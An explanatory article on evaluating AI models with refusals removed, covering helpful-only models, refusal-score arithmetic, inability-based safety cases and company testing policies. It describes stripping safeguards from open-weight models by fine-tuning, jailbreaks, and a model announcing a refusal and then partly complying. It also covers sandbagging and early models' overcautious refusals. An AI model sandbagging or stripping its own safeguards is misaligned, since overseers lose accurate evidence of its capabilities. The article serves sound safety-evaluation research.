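# Testing AI models without refusal training for dangerous capabilities

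## What helpful-only and pre-mitigation models are

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use these versions to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The public version is poorly suited to these tests because the company has trained it to refuse such requests. A pre-mitigation model is nearly the same as a helpful-only model. It has no safety measures, either because the developer has not added them yet or because someone has removed them.

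In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. It compared the results with those of other models on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with high-concern viruses. GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, but on the rest it scored higher than GPT-5.5 and was among the best models SecureBio had tested. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer, Opus 4 would score below 10% and appear nearly useless for this work. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question.

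The refusal-corrected score is a model's accuracy on only the questions it attempts. It is of limited use here because it rests on under a tenth of the test, and the questions a model attempts may not be typical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model that took this test, recommends reading accuracy without refusals alongside raw accuracy and the refusal rate. A more direct remedy is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. How to make one depends on where the refusals come from.

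### Where refusals come from

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection. The models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) trained on 400 billion such fragments, mostly from web pages and books. Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it gets. Developers also filter the pretraining data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report published with the model on its abilities, risks and safeguards, mentions classifiers that keep out some harmful material. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge because of this filtering, it cannot answer questions that depend on it, and making the model more willing to answer will not help.

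Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and produces most of its refusals. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one method. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train against it. The core dataset had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The team used these comparisons to train a preference model, which scores a reply by how much people would prefer it, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give high-scoring replies.

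Refusing is easy for a model to learn. Bai and colleagues point out that a model can do well on harmful prompts by recognizing them and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which takes much less sophistication than being useful. Some of their early models were overcautious and recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. A model can learn to refuse without losing any knowledge, so a refusal by itself is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

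At release, the developer adds further safeguards outside the model. OpenAI serves the two larger GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output, or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Developers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, the text they place before the user's message. Anthropic found that such instructions on its claude.ai site improved its model's handling of harmful requests.

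A learned refusal comes from the model's own training and is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets, so it is copied with them. A system-level filter is a separate classifier that blocks or reroutes requests and answers. A developer can switch the filter off for a tester without changing the model, but learned refusals remain. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had disabled the biological filter, and the model still partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one DNA-design task.

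The provider's filter can also cause more refusals than the model itself. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes an experiment in which AI agents judged whether they should accept various biology tasks. In one setup with GPT-5.5, 60% of the routine tasks ended in refusal, and two-thirds of those refusals came from the provider's filter. The scoring method in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) guards against mistaking provider blocks for the model's own judgment. It counts model refusals and provider blocks separately, over the same set of attempts, and adds them to get total refusal.

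### What the labels cover

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines refusal broadly, as the mechanism by which a model returns a non-informative response, whether the cause is in the weights or in a classifier. A pre-mitigation model, in this usage, refuses nothing. It should also be at least about as capable as the finished model on uncontroversial subjects, because a version that complies with everything but has become worse at biology would not represent the finished model well. A post-mitigation model has had refusal training or other safety training, or has filters around it, and usually both.

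The GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested did not quite fit either definition, because its filter was off but its learned refusals were still in place. For the next model, SecureBio also got a fully refusal-free version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls this version "railfree", which it treats as a synonym of "helpful-only" and defines as having no system-level guardrails and no learned refusals. On a task about DNA-synthesis screening, with filters disabled for both versions, the launch candidate (the checkpoint, or saved copy, that OpenAI intended to release) refused outright, while the railfree version did the task.

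Companies use these terms more loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has more permissive safeguards for vetted users. The card once describes Mythos as having no safeguards, but it also reports that Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos is therefore a finished model with some outer filters relaxed. The helpful-only version is a different model, which Anthropic tested separately on simulated influence campaigns.

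### Four versions that may pass for refusal-free

A base model is awkward to test because it does not reliably follow instructions, so a low score may only mean that it failed to treat the question as a question. People sometimes treat it as the natural "before" version because it has not yet been trained to refuse, but it may still decline. Askell and colleagues got such models to behave like assistants with a prompt of about 4,600 words of fictional conversations. None of those conversations showed the assistant refusing anything dangerous, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior.

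A checkpoint from before safety training is a better candidate where one exists. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for the company's o-series reasoning models in which developers first train a model for helpfulness "without any safety-relevant data". They then teach it the text of the safety rules, first through worked examples and then through reinforcement learning. A copy saved at the end of the helpfulness stage has had no safety training. But it also lacks all the other later training, including reinforcement learning that aims to make the model use its reasoning more effectively, so it may be somewhat weaker than the product.

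A parallel helpful-only version has the same starting point as the released model but goes through its own post-training, without the harmlessness data. Helpful-only models began this way, as a research tool unconnected to weapons testing. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and included polite refusal of dangerous requests under "harmless". The following year, Bai and colleagues trained some models on helpfulness data only and others on both kinds, largely to measure how far the two aims conflict. They found that the aims conflict a good deal. Preference models trained mainly on one aim did much worse than chance at judging the other, and the purely helpful assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful behavior. In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Anthropic's researchers started with purely helpful models and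 then trained them to be harmless.

Developers later began using these models in safety testing. Anthropic ran its weapons-related tests of the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on a "low-refusal" version, and OpenAI published scores for its o1 model from before and after mitigation. Bowen and colleagues, who surveyed these reports, complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how often the "low-refusal" version still refused requests.

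The remaining route is to take the finished model and train it to stop refusing. OpenAI researchers did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. After some further training, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts was near 0%, and they report that the approach can preserve scores on general benchmarks. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research group, removed safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models for *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. They define the "safety gap" as the difference between what a model's training leads it to refuse and what it can do once the safeguards are gone. They found that removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in the larger models.

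A developer's description does not always make clear whether harmlessness training was undone or left out. For example, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes its helpful-only snapshots as models with safeguards and harmlessness training removed, which could mean either.

### Why there may be no "before"

Many models have no "pre-mitigation" point in their training, because developers teach helpfulness and refusal together. Bai and colleagues, for example, mixed comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness and trained their main assistant on the combined preference score. The assistant was learning to be useful and to decline harmful requests throughout that training, so no copy saved partway through had learned only to be useful.

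A newer OpenAI method makes the entanglement explicit. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each reply to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and use the product as the reward:

*r = h × s*

To illustrate with made-up figures, a reply that answers a dangerous question in full (*h* = 0.9) but clearly breaks the safety policy (*s* = 0) gets a reward of 0. A reply that withholds the dangerous part but offers something else useful (*h* = 0.5, *s* = 1) gets 0.5. This training has no separate refusal component that a tester could remove, and the supervised stage before it already teaches the model to hold back. Bowen and colleagues conclude that where no earlier version exists, the developer has to build a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation.

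### Safe completions

The same OpenAI work also makes it harder to define a refusal. Under the older approach, a model either complied or refused, and small changes in wording could change which it did. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about fireworks ignition but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. Yuan and colleagues train models to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a refusal with an explanation and some alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives high-level guidance but leaves out operational detail. On malicious prompts, graders rated the safe replies of a model trained this way more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than those of a matched model with ordinary refusal training.

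Safe completions make a model's ability harder to measure. A safe completion is on topic and may be correct as far as it goes, but it lacks the details needed for credit, so a grader could easily mark it wrong. For one 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, OpenAI therefore reports two scores, one as graded and one that counts every refusal and safe completion as a success. GPT-5.4 scored 65% as graded and 83.8% by the second method. OpenAI's human expert baseline was 80%, so the scoring of about eleven questions determined whether the model was above or below it. The higher score is generous, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

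Refusal-corrected scores can also discard some evidence of what a model can do, because they exclude runs in which the model states a refusal but carries on anyway. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. On one protein-design task, every run contained a refusal statement, but the score was still above zero.

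### Capability thresholds and inability claims

These scores matter because companies base decisions on them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats, and its "Critical" threshold is roughly the ability to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has two similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model with CB-2 capabilities could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

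Saying that a model falls below such a threshold is an inability claim, meaning that the model is safe in this respect because it cannot do the dangerous thing even if it tries. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes this claim about gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so its refusals offer little protection. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model adversarially, and its safety advisory group concluded that even then it did not reach the High threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity.

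A developer can also accept that a model is dangerous and argue that refusals and filters control the danger. That argument requires tests of the version people will use. Developers often make both kinds of claim together. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation on its own, and that the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result would still apply if someone got past the refusals.

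## The argument for testing without refusals, and its limits

A developer who says that a model cannot do something dangerous must explain how test scores support that claim. Since 2024, researchers have been writing out this reasoning in full as "safety cases". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in early 2025 that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. AI researchers later borrowed it.

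### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (an inability argument), is in jail (a control argument), or could steal it but isn't a thief (a trustworthiness argument). In these terms, an outside filter supports a control argument, and a learned refusal supports a trustworthiness argument because refusing is a way the model behaves. Neither supports an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as the system not being capable of something "even absent any safeguards".

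Clymer and colleagues' inability argument has six premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out how users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that cannot do them could not carry out those strategies either.
3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks, even after training that aims to make it succeed.
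4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real users, or the AI system, would be.

A refusal invalidates the argument at premise 3, which is about what the system cannot do. Completing a proxy task shows that a model has the ability, but failing shows that it lacks the ability only if it tried, and a model that refuses has not tried. Refusals also conflict with premise 1, which concerns an unrestricted system. A model that still refuses is restricted, so its score is evidence about a different system from the one in the premise.

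In principle, the training in premise 3 solves this problem, because training a model on worked solutions to the proxy tasks will probably also remove much of its tendency to refuse. But Clymer and colleagues list several ways the training could fail to bring out an ability. The worked solutions may be too few, too similar, or based on an approach that doesn't suit the model. The training process may go wrong, and a sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist it. Clymer and colleagues thought that researchers did not yet understand well when this kind of training is reliable.

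Goemans and colleagues worked out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. They ask, among other things, whether a model could raise a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, to the level of someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. Their proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a practice system. Their template includes an explicit claim that the testers drew out the model's abilities as fully as the risk requires. They note that this claim could be false because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately did worse than it could.

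That list doesn't include refusal as a separate item. Accepting a refusal presumably counts as not trying hard enough, since a determined attacker would do more. However, the template allows testers to make less effort when they have an unskilled attacker in mind, and such an attacker might never get past the refusals. A tester could therefore leave the refusals in place and still appear to have followed this step. The result would then be weak evidence about the model "absent any safeguards", which is what the case is meant to provide. Goemans and colleagues assume, without supporting the claim, that their two causes of failure cover everything important.

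A single weak premise matters a great deal, because all of them have to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how much for a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each one. To be 95% confident overall, with the same confidence *p* in each component, a developer needs

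*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993

Barrett and colleagues expected 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these components, and the fragment was only a small part of the full case. The six premises above can be treated the same way. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the model refused so much that there are only even odds that its failures reflect inability, the figure drops to 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or about 39%, however careful the rest of the work was. (These are rough illustrations, since the premises are probably not independent.)

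Clymer and colleagues' main remedy for such doubts is a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, it doesn't matter much if the testers missed a clever prompt or a useful piece of software. The margin works less well against refusals, because a model may decline the easy version for the same reason it declines the hard one. The margin will then look large regardless of what the model can do.

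### The arithmetic of refusals

The effect of refusals on a score is simple to calculate. Let *r* be the refusal rate, and *a* the accuracy on the items the model answered. If each refusal counts as a wrong answer, then

raw score = (1 − *r*)*a*

Now let *b* be the accuracy the model would have had on the refused items. If it had refused nothing, its accuracy on the whole test would have been

(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

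Nobody observes *b*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. So accuracy on all items lies between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*. The width of this range is *r*, no matter how well the model did on the items it answered.

Take an invented test with 100 tasks. The model refuses 40 and gets 30 of the other 60 right, so *r* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.5. The raw score is 30% and the refusal-corrected score is 50%. The accuracy on all 100 tasks depends on the 40 refusals:

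| Refused tasks the model could have done | Accuracy on all 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 30% |
| 8 of 40 | 38% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% |
| 30 of 40 | 60% |
| 40 of 40 | 70% |

Suppose the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 60%. The raw score of 30% and the refusal-corrected score are both below that threshold, but the test doesn't rule out that the model can reach it, because the model would need to answer only 30 of the 40 refused tasks correctly.

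Refusals leave it unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold only when the threshold falls inside the range. If the threshold were 75%, the test would show that the model falls short despite the 40 refusals, because it would reach only 70% even if it passed every refused task. If the threshold were 25%, the model would already have crossed it. OpenAI's two scores for GPT-5.4 on its biology test are in effect the two ends of such a range, and the company's expert baseline falls between them.

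When a model refuses almost everything, the range covers nearly the whole scale, so the test is close to useless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes such a case. After the researchers removed selected parts of some models, a few of the models refused almost all requests involving harmful content, even requests to recognize it or explain why it was harmful. The researchers could not tell whether the abilities had survived behind what they call a "refusal gate" until they found a way past it.

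The refusal-corrected score is one guess within the range, and it assumes that *b* = *a*, meaning that the model would have done exactly as well on the refused items as on the others. But models refuse items that look dangerous, not a random sample. The corrected score is too high if the model would have done worse on those items, perhaps because they are more specialized than the rest of the test, and too low if they are easy questions in alarming wording. In the invented example, if the model could have done 36 of the 40 refused tasks, its real accuracy would be 66%, compared with the corrected score of 50%.

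Even if the two groups are equally difficult on average, the refused items are often the ones the developer most wants to know about. A test of biological knowledge might include many routine laboratory questions and a few about the steps that are hardest for an attacker. A model that answers the routine questions and refuses the others can get a respectable corrected score that contains almost no information about the hard steps.

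### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each reply as either a refusal or a real attempt. Many replies are neither, and graders differ on how to count them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies to harmless requests into compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal, and full refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal as refusing too much. The grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) allow only two outcomes, and a partial answer that includes harmful details counts as compliance. So the same reply can raise the refusal rate under one set of rules and not under another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) also counts a useful partial step as harmful assistance, even if the reply includes a refusal sentence. But it keeps some unclear or endlessly repetitive replies in the total as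 neither refusal nor compliance, so the refusal and compliance rates need not add up to 100%. When they don't, 1 − *r* is not the share of items the model really attempted.

These choices change the range. Suppose 10 of the 30 wrong answers in the invented example were partial refusals. If the grader counts them as attempts, the ceiling stays at 70%. If the grader counts them as refusals, *r* rises to 0.5 and the ceiling to 80%, while the raw score stays at 30%.

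Safe completions make this worse, because a model that gives one can look as if it is trying. If the grader marks a safe completion as an ordinary wrong answer, the model's caution lowers *a* and leaves *r* unchanged. The range is then too low, and the reader can't tell from the score. Counting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is especially likely to miss these replies.

Sandbagging is the extreme case. A model that deliberately answered 70 of 100 questions wrong and refused none would score 30% with a range of zero width, which would look like a clean result. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but those models are now two years old. Using a helpful-only model doesn't completely solve the problem, because training a model to comply with requests removes its open refusals but doesn't guarantee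 that it does its best.

The refusal rate must also come from the same test, in the same format. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models could act through software tools. All eight refused less often when they had tools and an instruction to use them. The drop ranged from about 16 percentage points in one model to 84 in another, which went from refusing 94% of the requests to 10%. A refusal rate from a chat test therefore can't be used in the formula for a test in which the model works as an agent. Even within one format the rate may not be stable, since *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models can switch between helping and declining after minor rewording, and that averages over many prompts can hide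 this.

### When a model that refuses is good enough

The width of the range equals the refusal rate, so a developer doesn't always need a refusal-free version. If the model in the invented example had refused only 2 tasks and got 49 of the other 98 right, its accuracy on all 100 would lie between 49% and 51%. It would be below the 60% threshold even if it could have got both refused tasks right.

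Bowen and colleagues relied on this in their experiments because they had no access to the companies' refusal-free versions. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions designed to reflect dangerous knowledge while being innocuous enough not to trigger safeguards. The released models refused almost none of them. Bowen and colleagues treated the scores as a lower bound on what the refusal-free versions could do, and as a close enough substitute to illustrate their point.

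I would expect few objections to that for multiple-choice questions, but the approach has a cost.

Questions mild enough to avoid refusals are also further from the conduct that worries people. They test whether a model knows certain facts, but are much weaker evidence of whether it could guide someone through a long practical task. Premise 2 requires that failure on the proxy tasks implies inability to do the real ones, which is harder to defend the milder the questions are. A developer can often get the refusal rate close to zero by choosing milder questions, but this replaces doubt about whether refusals lowered the score with doubt about whether the test measures the dangerous capability.

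### Why ability behind a refusal matters

This matters because refusals can fail, and Bowen and colleagues give several reasons to expect that they will. Users have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of models that companies offer over the internet. Thieves or insiders could take a model's weights and run it without the protections the company puts around it. If the weights are open, anyone can retrain the model. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively withdraw such a model once other people have copies.

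### Whether one kind of test is enough

A reasonable objection to testing without refusals is that the public will use the released system, with its refusals and filters, and harm depends on what that system does for them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, describes such a capability as a potential. Whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting, and any filtering of the model's output. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about what users already have. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work found no significant effect from mid-2025 models. A high score from a refusal-free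 model is therefore at least two steps from harm, because someone would have to get past the safeguards and then succeed in the physical world.

On this view, a developer needs only one sound argument for each risk and can choose which one to make. If the model lacks a dangerous ability, its refusals prevent no harm, and there is little point in measuring them. If the safeguards are reliable, people can't use the ability even if the model has it. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a safety standard in this form: a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well enough. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming* allows for a narrower inability argument, that a system cannot cause harm in one particular deployment setting. Building a refusal-free version also has risks, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge,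 because it creates a more dangerous model that someone could steal. A company with strong safeguards could reasonably question whether to build one.

Bowen and colleagues reply that safety tests have a second purpose, which is to inform plans for the future. Suppose a model turns out to have no dangerous abilities. Testing its refusals still shows whether the company's safeguards work, before a more capable successor needs them. Now suppose that a model refuses everything dangerous. Testing its abilities still shows how bad things could get if the safeguards fail, and so how much effort to spend on protecting the weights. Bowen and colleagues set out the four possible combinations:

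| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to offer as a service, and to release the weights | May be safe to release, but the company needs better safeguards before its next models |
| **Tests find dangerous ability** | May be safe as a restricted service; the company should keep the weights secret and secure, and let users retrain the model only once safeguards are highly reliable | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

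A company needs to test both versions of a model to place it in the table. Tests of the released version show whether it refuses, which determines the column, and tests of the refusal-free version show whether the model has the dangerous capability, which determines the row. The public would see much the same refusals from the models in the top left and bottom left boxes, but releasing the weights would probably be fine for one and clearly unsafe for the other.

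Bowen and colleagues describe the opposing view as the idea that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case, and they cite a 1997 standard from the UK Ministry of Defence. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is close to a straw man, because in established safety engineering, people start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system is retired, so testing continues after release. They add that AI researchers may have caused the misunderstanding by focusing their own safety cases on the moment of release. The criticism seems fair, but it does little to weaken Bowen and colleagues' recommendation. If a safety case has to last for a system's whole life, the developer has more reason to find out both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

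Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers tend to call a model safe because they looked for problems at the end of development and found none. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The objection applies to any inability argument that rests mainly on test scores. Removing refusals improves the search for problems, but the evidence is still that developers looked and found none.

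Inability arguments and safeguard arguments are also not fully interchangeable. A good inability argument doesn't depend on safeguards, so for the risk it covers, it can be enough to justify a release. In 2024 AISI took roughly this position on certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. It considered arguments from capability tests sufficient because models of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. A developer who relies on safeguards, however, still has to assume something about the model's abilities, even if it never tested them. Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for control arguments. How secure the weights need to be depends on who would want to steal them and what they could do with them, and both depend on the model's abilities.

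Having both arguments can make a case much stronger if they are independent. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and 90% confident that its safeguards would hold if it had one. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting one claim with several different arguments might avoid the need for the very high confidence that a single chain of argument requires. But if the developer measured ability on a model that refuses, the two judgments aren't independent. The low score and the confidence in the safeguards would come from the same refusals, and someone who got past them would defeat both arguments. This is probably the best reason to test a version without refusals even when the safeguards look good.

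Developers will also be less able to use the inability argument over time. Clymer and colleagues rate it as strong for weak systems but say it scales poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. Once a model has probably crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had, the developer has to rely on safeguards for that risk. Testing the model without refusals then mainly shows how much depends on those safeguards.

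Reasoning alone cannot show which of the four boxes a particular model belongs in. The formula gives the range of possible scores, and only a test without refusals can narrow down where in that range a model falls. Reasoning also cannot establish that a helpful-only version is as capable as the model people will use, or how often determined users get past particular safeguards. Where to draw the line between the rows is partly a judgment about real-world harm. When Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on four commercial models, raising the acceptable score on the chemistry test from 60% to 80% moved two of them out of the dangerous row.

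## What company policies and regulators require to be tested

AI companies' own policies and a few laws and official codes govern which version of a model a developer should test. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed in writing to run dangerous-capability tests on a version that doesn't refuse. The European Union's Code of Practice goes into more detail and gives outside testers a claim to such a version, but it doesn't oblige a company to build one. These documents show what companies have promised or must do, but only test reports and outside checks can show whether they did it.

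### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the company to run the same evaluations on a model with and without safety measures, and to give each risk area, such as cybersecurity, a separate rating for each version, from low to critical. The tests without safety measures would cover what OpenAI called the "worst known case" by using both base models with well-designed prompts and copies that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested.

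The two ratings controlled different decisions:

- If the pre-mitigation rating reached "high", OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the model.
- OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was "medium" or lower.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation rating was "high" or lower.

It makes sense to base security requirements on a model's rating before mitigation and sales decisions on its rating afterward, since a thief could strip out the refusals, while an ordinary customer gets the version with safeguards. OpenAI could therefore sell a model rated "high" for cybersecurity before mitigation and "medium" after it, provided that the company had secured the weights.

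On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced this scheme with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has no paired ratings and uses the High and Critical capability thresholds. In its tests, OpenAI tries to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model it plans to deploy. It uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate variant. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model.

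A model that reaches the High threshold still needs strong security, and OpenAI still can't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI no longer commits to repeating the capability evaluations on the safeguarded version. Instead, it compiles a Safeguards Report, with measures of effectiveness chosen for each safeguard. This may be better evidence about the safeguards, because a low score on a capability test doesn't show how well a model resists a determined user. However, it doesn't give outsiders scores with and without safeguards to compare.

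The clause on refusals limits how often the model can refuse, not how OpenAI trains it, so a finished model that refused almost nothing on the tests would qualify. OpenAI gives no figure for "negligible" and doesn't commit to publishing the refusal rate. The clause also predates the company's work on safe completions, and it is unclear whether these count as refusals. If they don't, a variant could meet the condition and still withhold a lot of information.

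OpenAI is more cautious about sandbagging. It suggests finding a testing method that overcomes the problem, or else using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The equivalent for refusals would be to count every refused item as a success, as OpenAI did for one of its two GPT-5.4 biology scores.

The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) only if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. If a model might be dangerous before release, OpenAI will also choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so the company has considerable discretion over what it tests and when.

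In his critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the 2025 version was clearer than the old one about how evaluations and mitigations fit together. But he complained that its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The testing clause has a similar weakness, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell from it how many refusals would be too many.

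In May 2026 the company added a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It describes the evaluations and the risk tiers but doesn't name the version of the model to be tested. This doesn't cancel the 2025 clause. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it was still using that framework in August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. But OpenAI made its public promise about refusals in the voluntary document, and did not repeat it in the one it wrote with regulators in mind. (For EU purposes the newer document is only a public summary, so the full text that OpenAI must give the authorities may be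 more specific.)

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* many times since September 2023. Version 2.2, effective May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model with ordinary safeguards if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. To show that a model was that far below them, Anthropic had to assume that people might jailbreak it or steal its weights, and therefore had to test models without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could hide their capabilities.

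Anthropic described how to prepare the model, while OpenAI described how the model should behave during the test. A model without harmlessness training can still refuse some requests, as base models do, so Anthropic's condition doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate. OpenAI's condition does guarantee one, but a company could meet it by choosing milder questions.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework", introduced Risk Reports, with rules on their contents and on outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8. Its structure has changed so much that the sentence from version 2.2 can't be assumed to describe the current rule. Anthropic continued testing helpful-only models, including a version of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, but a company can drop a practice more easily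 than a written duty. It can also change a voluntary policy quickly, as the move from 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months shows.

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the framework describes how the company evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system.

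Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025), version 1.1 of Meta's (July 2025) and xAI's (August 2025). Google and xAI made a more detailed commitment on model versions by signing the EU Code's safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on testing. Google signed the whole Code and xAI signed only that chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

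### The EU Code of Practice

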